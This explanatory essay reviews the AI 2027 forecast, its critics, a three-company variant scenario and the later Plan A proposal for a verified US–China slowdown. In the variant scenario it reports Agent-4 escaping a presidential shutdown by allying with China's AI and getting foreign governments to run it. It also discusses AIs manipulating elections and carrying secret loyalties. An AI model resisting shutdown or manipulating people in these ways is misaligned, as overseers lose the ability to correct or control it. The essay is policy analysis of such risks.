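Both endings give OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its American rivals. In his MIRI review, Harms calls this "very wrong". He saw OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close together in April 2025, and expected them to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results. Close rivals could make it harder for OpenBrain to slow down, but they could also provide the independent AI that Buterin's defence requires.

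The *AI 2027* team replied early on that most industries have a technological leader, and that a fast intelligence explosion would turn even a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. In the story, for example, Agent-4's copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027, so a company following the same path one month later would be about four years of ordinary progress behind.

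That reply depends on the enormous speedup. Inference Magazine's reviewer doubts it, arguing that a shortage of compute for experiments is the main limit on AI research. *AI 2027* estimates that AIs able to do all of a company's coding would make research five times faster, while the reviewer expects something between 20% faster and three times faster. The reviewer also questions whether a large lead would let one country dominate the other, and finds the leaders' behaviour extremely unrealistic, arguing that great powers would be frightened of upsetting nuclear deterrence, not "jubilant" at the chance of victory. This counts against the President's choices in both endings, although in the scenario his AI warns him of nuclear war before he chooses to race.

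One of the scenario's authors conceded to Harms that the race looked closer than he had realised, but he still thought one company might gain a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

At the start of 2026, the authors saw several American companies competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which this competition continues. A researcher on the MATS training programme wrote it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month. The companies hurry to sell their models, and a NeuroMorph model makes a change to hospital software that kills four patients. Public anger leads to closer government supervision and more spending on safety. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, develops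 Elara-3, an AI with the goals its makers intended.

The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but he decides that Agent-4 is too likely to be misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down. This time Agent-4 has prepared. It has an ally in China's leading AI, and it persuades other governments to run it as protection against American dominance. War seems close when the AIs reach a bargain.

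| | Slowdown ending | Three-company scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest US rivals | 3–9 months behind | 1 month behind |
| Agent-4 after the decision to stop it | Doesn't resist | Survives abroad and bargains |
| Source of the aligned AI | OpenBrain builds a replacement | Elaris already has one |
| Who receives the extra US compute | OpenBrain | Elaris |
| Rights to space | Most to the American side | 25% to the American side, 75% to two misaligned AIs |

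People survive but permanently lose three-quarters of the resources in space. For several months, governments also switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute to enforce the bargain.

Elara-3 is close to the slightly weaker but trustworthy AI that Buterin had in mind. Competition helps produce it, because with more companies trying, it's more likely that one will succeed at alignment. But Elara-3 catches up only after the President gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute, which is the kind of concentration Buterin wants to avoid.

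The new scenario is also a poor test of the effect of competition alone, because its writer had Agent-4 resist and made alignment slightly easier and the government more competent. The writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The AI Futures Project post acknowledges that close competition would put more pressure on companies to neglect safety, but this matters little in the story because OpenBrain was using only 3% of its compute for alignment anyway. Kokotajlo found the result somewhat too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have followed.

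### Who controls the AI afterwards?

AI 2027 would not recommend the Slowdown ending even if everything in it went to plan, because it leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful technology in the world. By late 2027 the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. In the 2028 election campaign, the opposition candidate objects that nobody elected the committee and wants Congress to control the AI. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

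*AI 2027* explains why such control could become permanent. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them and carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A ruler with loyal AIs could replace the soldiers with robots and the officials with software. Elections might continue, but the AIs could manipulate public opinion so well that voting no longer mattered. Someone could also give the AIs secret loyalties and have them pass these on to later AIs.

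In the story, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, but some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Readable reasoning makes secret loyalties harder to hide, every committee member can inspect the records of how the others use the AI, and the whole committee must approve changes to its goals. These rules protect the members from one another much more than they protect everyone else from the committee. The committee gives both parties equal access to the AI before the 2028 election, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise expose it. Harms thinks this political calm is wishful and can't see what would sustain it.

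The authors don't regard a takeover by the committee as inevitable. Developers could train AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could share powerful abilities among many people. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview about the authors' later work, call this ending an "irreversible concentration of power", but the scenario leaves open whether the committee gives up control.

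In his exchange with Buterin, Kokotajlo agreed that building a single dominant AI is not the only path. He wants countries to govern AI development together, in an arrangement no more dominant than the UN Security Council. Plan A, a later proposal from the AI 2027 team, would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios.

The Slowdown ending would be hard to fix just by removing its concentration of power. OpenBrain can spend months being cautious because the President closes its US rivals' projects and sells it most of their chips. If those companies kept their chips, power would be less concentrated, but OpenBrain would have much more trouble regaining its lead over DeepCent.

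## Does the scenario encourage the race it warns of?

Critics worry that AI 2027 could help cause the race it describes. The scenario vividly presents a US–China contest as the default outcome, which could convince officials who read it that the other country won't stop. If they then speed up their own country's AI projects, the rival may see this and do the same.

### How a forecast could speed up a race

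Soon after the scenario appeared, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, wrote in a post that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation about her post, she argued that the authors' forecasting credentials and smooth storytelling make the events look inevitable, especially to readers new to the subject. She wanted the authors to mark the points where a company or a government could change the outcome.

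Huang worried more about the scenario causing despair than about it encouraging a race. A friend of hers in AI safety had found it depressing. But she also compared forecasts to venture capital, where hype leads investors to fund an idea and the idea then wins because of their money. Her interviewer gave an example closer to an arms race, from national security war games. People who start by assuming that a rival wants to escalate tend to read everything it does as escalation, and their response then provokes the rival to escalate.

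In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson apply this reasoning to AI. They call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else) a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Both arguments concern race talk in general. Arbel and Tokson take their examples from politicians, officials and lobbyists, and don't mention AI 2027.

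The critics also reject the scenario's central premise, because they think AI knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to win permanently. They consider self-improving AI a possible exception but doubt that it would produce a lasting lead. If AI 2027 is right about the intelligence explosion, a small lead could matter a great deal, and the race would be a real danger that somebody ought to describe, even though describing it could make it worse.

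By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her post that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said they planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading. He also preferred a broad public debate to a few powerful people using their influence behind the scenes. Huang found this reasonable but thought he underrated his influence. She asked why the authors hadn't waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together. The recommendations came out 15 months later.

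### Two endings and a missing third

The day after publication, the blogger sergey, in *LessDoom*, worried about the opposite, that the scenario would persuade Americans to slow down. The slowdown ending leads to abundance and democracy, and the race ending leads to everyone's death. Most people, sergey thought, would ignore the disclaimers and see a policy endorsement. Neither ending shows Chinese companies winning, which sergey considered the main risk of slowing down, so sergey asked the authors to write that ending too.

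A commenter replied that when one country slows down, the other can slow down too. The commenter added that Chinese leaders seemed less interested in racing than Americans assume, and that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it.

Sergey's essay is a small example of the second step. Sergey had just read a story in which racing kills everyone, and still argued against an American slowdown because China might win. Sergey may well have held this view before reading the story.

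AI 2027 denies in a footnote that it is an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, saying "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass" (quoted by a commenter in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong discussion). This answers a charge about intentions, but a forecast can also have unintended effects. The plot is a better defence, because an official who believed both endings would have little reason to hurry. Racing leads to extinction in one ending, and in the other the United States survives the race with a lot of luck and a small committee is left in control.

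But the Slowdown ending weakens this defence. In it, people survive even though the United States pauses only briefly and then beats China without a genuine treaty. A reader could conclude that America should race more carefully rather than stop. Huang noted that this ending contains little coordination. It relies instead on technical work, luck and what the authors call "virtuous people winning power struggles".

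### The advice on chips

Of the AI Futures Project's writings, *Why America Wins* comes closest to encouraging the race. It states a preference for the two countries to stop racing and agree on an international framework. But it then tells readers who care more about the arms race that "we can't think of anything more important than enforcing chip sanctions". It argues that a government that understood the stakes would rank this above Ukraine, immigration and even national defence. It says a few hundred million dollars would be enough to "decisively win the AI race", a figure rounded up from a CNAS recommendation of $57 million.

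The preference for a treaty can be consistent with the advice on chips. A country that is losing has more reason to want a treaty, so strict controls could make China more willing to negotiate. A longer lead would also give American companies more time to be careful. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes a similar case in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures, and argues that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

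But the country that is ahead has less reason to sign. In the Race ending, OpenBrain's leaders reject China's largest offer because they are winning. If that is realistic, stricter controls would make Beijing more eager for a deal and Washington less so. China might also see the controls as preparation for the "total American domination of the future" that *Why America Wins* describes as a possible result.

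The two pieces of advice are therefore consistent only if Washington means to trade its lead for an agreement. *Why America Wins* doesn't propose that trade. It suggests a treaty if an administration wants to be friendly to China, and tougher controls if it wants to "play hardball". Readers who take only the advice on controls learn how to win a race that the authors expect to end in disaster.

Kokotajlo has since softened this advice. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with him, list "enforcing or repealing export controls" among several smaller steps for policymakers. He now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

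### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the post that launched Plan A on 9 July, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Like AI 2027, the plan is a story, but this time the authors chose the main decision because they want governments to make it. In 2029, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

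Kokotajlo described four principles behind the deal. Governments buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations and the model weights private. Companies in many countries can then catch up, so that no small group controls the best AI. Finally, the deal has to be reversible, so that if it collapses, the world should return roughly to where it was before, without a decade's worth of extra chips to race with.

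Development doesn't stop under the plan. AIs reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and governments then hold them there while people and AIs work on alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* compares this course with four others that Washington could take:

- Plan B is to fight China, by sabotaging rival projects to gain time.
- Plan C is to use up the American lead on safety work, roughly as OpenBrain does in the Slowdown ending.
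- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan S is to shut AI development down altogether.

The authors sympathise with Plan S but think that a shutdown would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Moving slowly also has risks, because agreements may not last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before they lapsed. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous AI cheaper to build, until someone could train it on hardware that inspectors would never find.

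### How each side would check the other

Neither government would have to trust the other's word. Alexander explains the checks in three stages. First, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. Inspectors at the factories confirm that the chips go to licensed buyers. Second, the countries locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the countries can trace many of the rest through sales records. This would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Third, all the chips, new and existing, go to licensed data centres, where each side installs monitoring equipment and sends auditors to check that nobody has tampered with it.

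A cheater could still use the missing 1.5%. The authors calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is another reason they don't want the slowdown to last indefinitely.

Outside research gives this scheme some support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost at less than $10 billion for the first hardware, and an extra 0.1% to 1% for each new data centre.

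Time is a bigger problem than money. Alexander says the monitoring technology is one or two years from being ready. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the authors' own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. On that forecast, a deal in 2029 would come after the automation it is supposed to prevent.

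Monitoring can detect cheating but can't stop a country from leaving the deal, so Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

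The slowdown itself creates a danger, because chips would pile up during the 2030s. Kokotajlo thinks that if the slowdown collapsed, the United States and China could be racing with ten or even 100 times as much compute as before. Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder. The extra chips could cause an intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented.

### Would both governments accept it?

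Friedman thinks that Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a deal both sides would accept. It offers China American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make, but a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both. He would start with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, inspections of declared civilian data centres, and relief from export controls in return for compliance.

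Plan A predicts that China will sign a deal partly because it fears falling behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, questions whether China will fall behind, and whether its leaders would see being several months behind as dangerous. One of Plan A's authors conceded in the comments that either doubt, if correct, would significantly undermine the argument, although the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. The evidence that Beijing isn't aiming for superintelligence strengthens the essay's point.

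The same essay objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both countries ban it. The writer thinks governments would want better rules than that before giving a rival the power to wreck their economies. The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation.

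The threat of mutual destruction may also be less stable than it sounds. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, the essay notes, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to identify a dangerous AI project. A country that depended less on AI might gain by triggering the destruction. Friedman adds that a false alarm could tempt either side to act first.

The LessWrong essay warns that the deal could let governments read almost everything people do with AI, because it allows only a small share of the world's AI compute to run without keeping records. The Plan A author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that the deal would still work if it allowed much more private use.

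Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, returns to the argument about self-fulfilling prophecy. He expects AI to cause serious political disruption inside both the United States and China, which could make their leaders cautious. He argues that Plan A, by building on distrust between the two governments, makes racing look like the default and restraint look naive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports Larsen's reply that people already think and talk this way, especially in Washington, and that a plan has to acknowledge it. Mowshowitz agrees, although he dislikes the race framing himself. Ngo could accept Larsen's reply and still think that repeating the race framing reinforces it.

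Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5–20% that governments adopt it or something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Friedman cites Plan A's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Even so, Plan A gives officials a detailed account of how the two countries could stop racing, which AI 2027 did not.

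### What readers in power have done

US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios. Arbel and Tokson quote him raising the concern that if America pauses AI development to focus on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is the second step of the feared chain, the belief that China wouldn't stop.

Vance did not necessarily get the idea from AI 2027. American politicians and companies were already using China as a reason to move fast, and Garrison Lovely criticised them for it in November 2024. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety-reporting rules for AI companies in January 2025, more than two months before AI 2027 appeared. Without reading the scenario, Vance might have reached the same view, or he might have been less worried about AI's dangers.

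Public statements from 2026 support both answers. In May, Anthropic called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It thought these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In its second scenario, China catches up by 2028. This resembles the ending that sergey thought was missing from AI 2027, but the cause is weak export controls rather than an American slowdown. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back.

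In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed letting the government block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause.

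None of these statements shows that AI 2027 caused either racing or restraint. The AI systems themselves are an obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic's May paper describes its own Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws, as a wake-up call that made action more urgent. Better evidence would be an official's account of a decision the scenario changed, or records showing that its arguments entered a policy debate where they had been absent.
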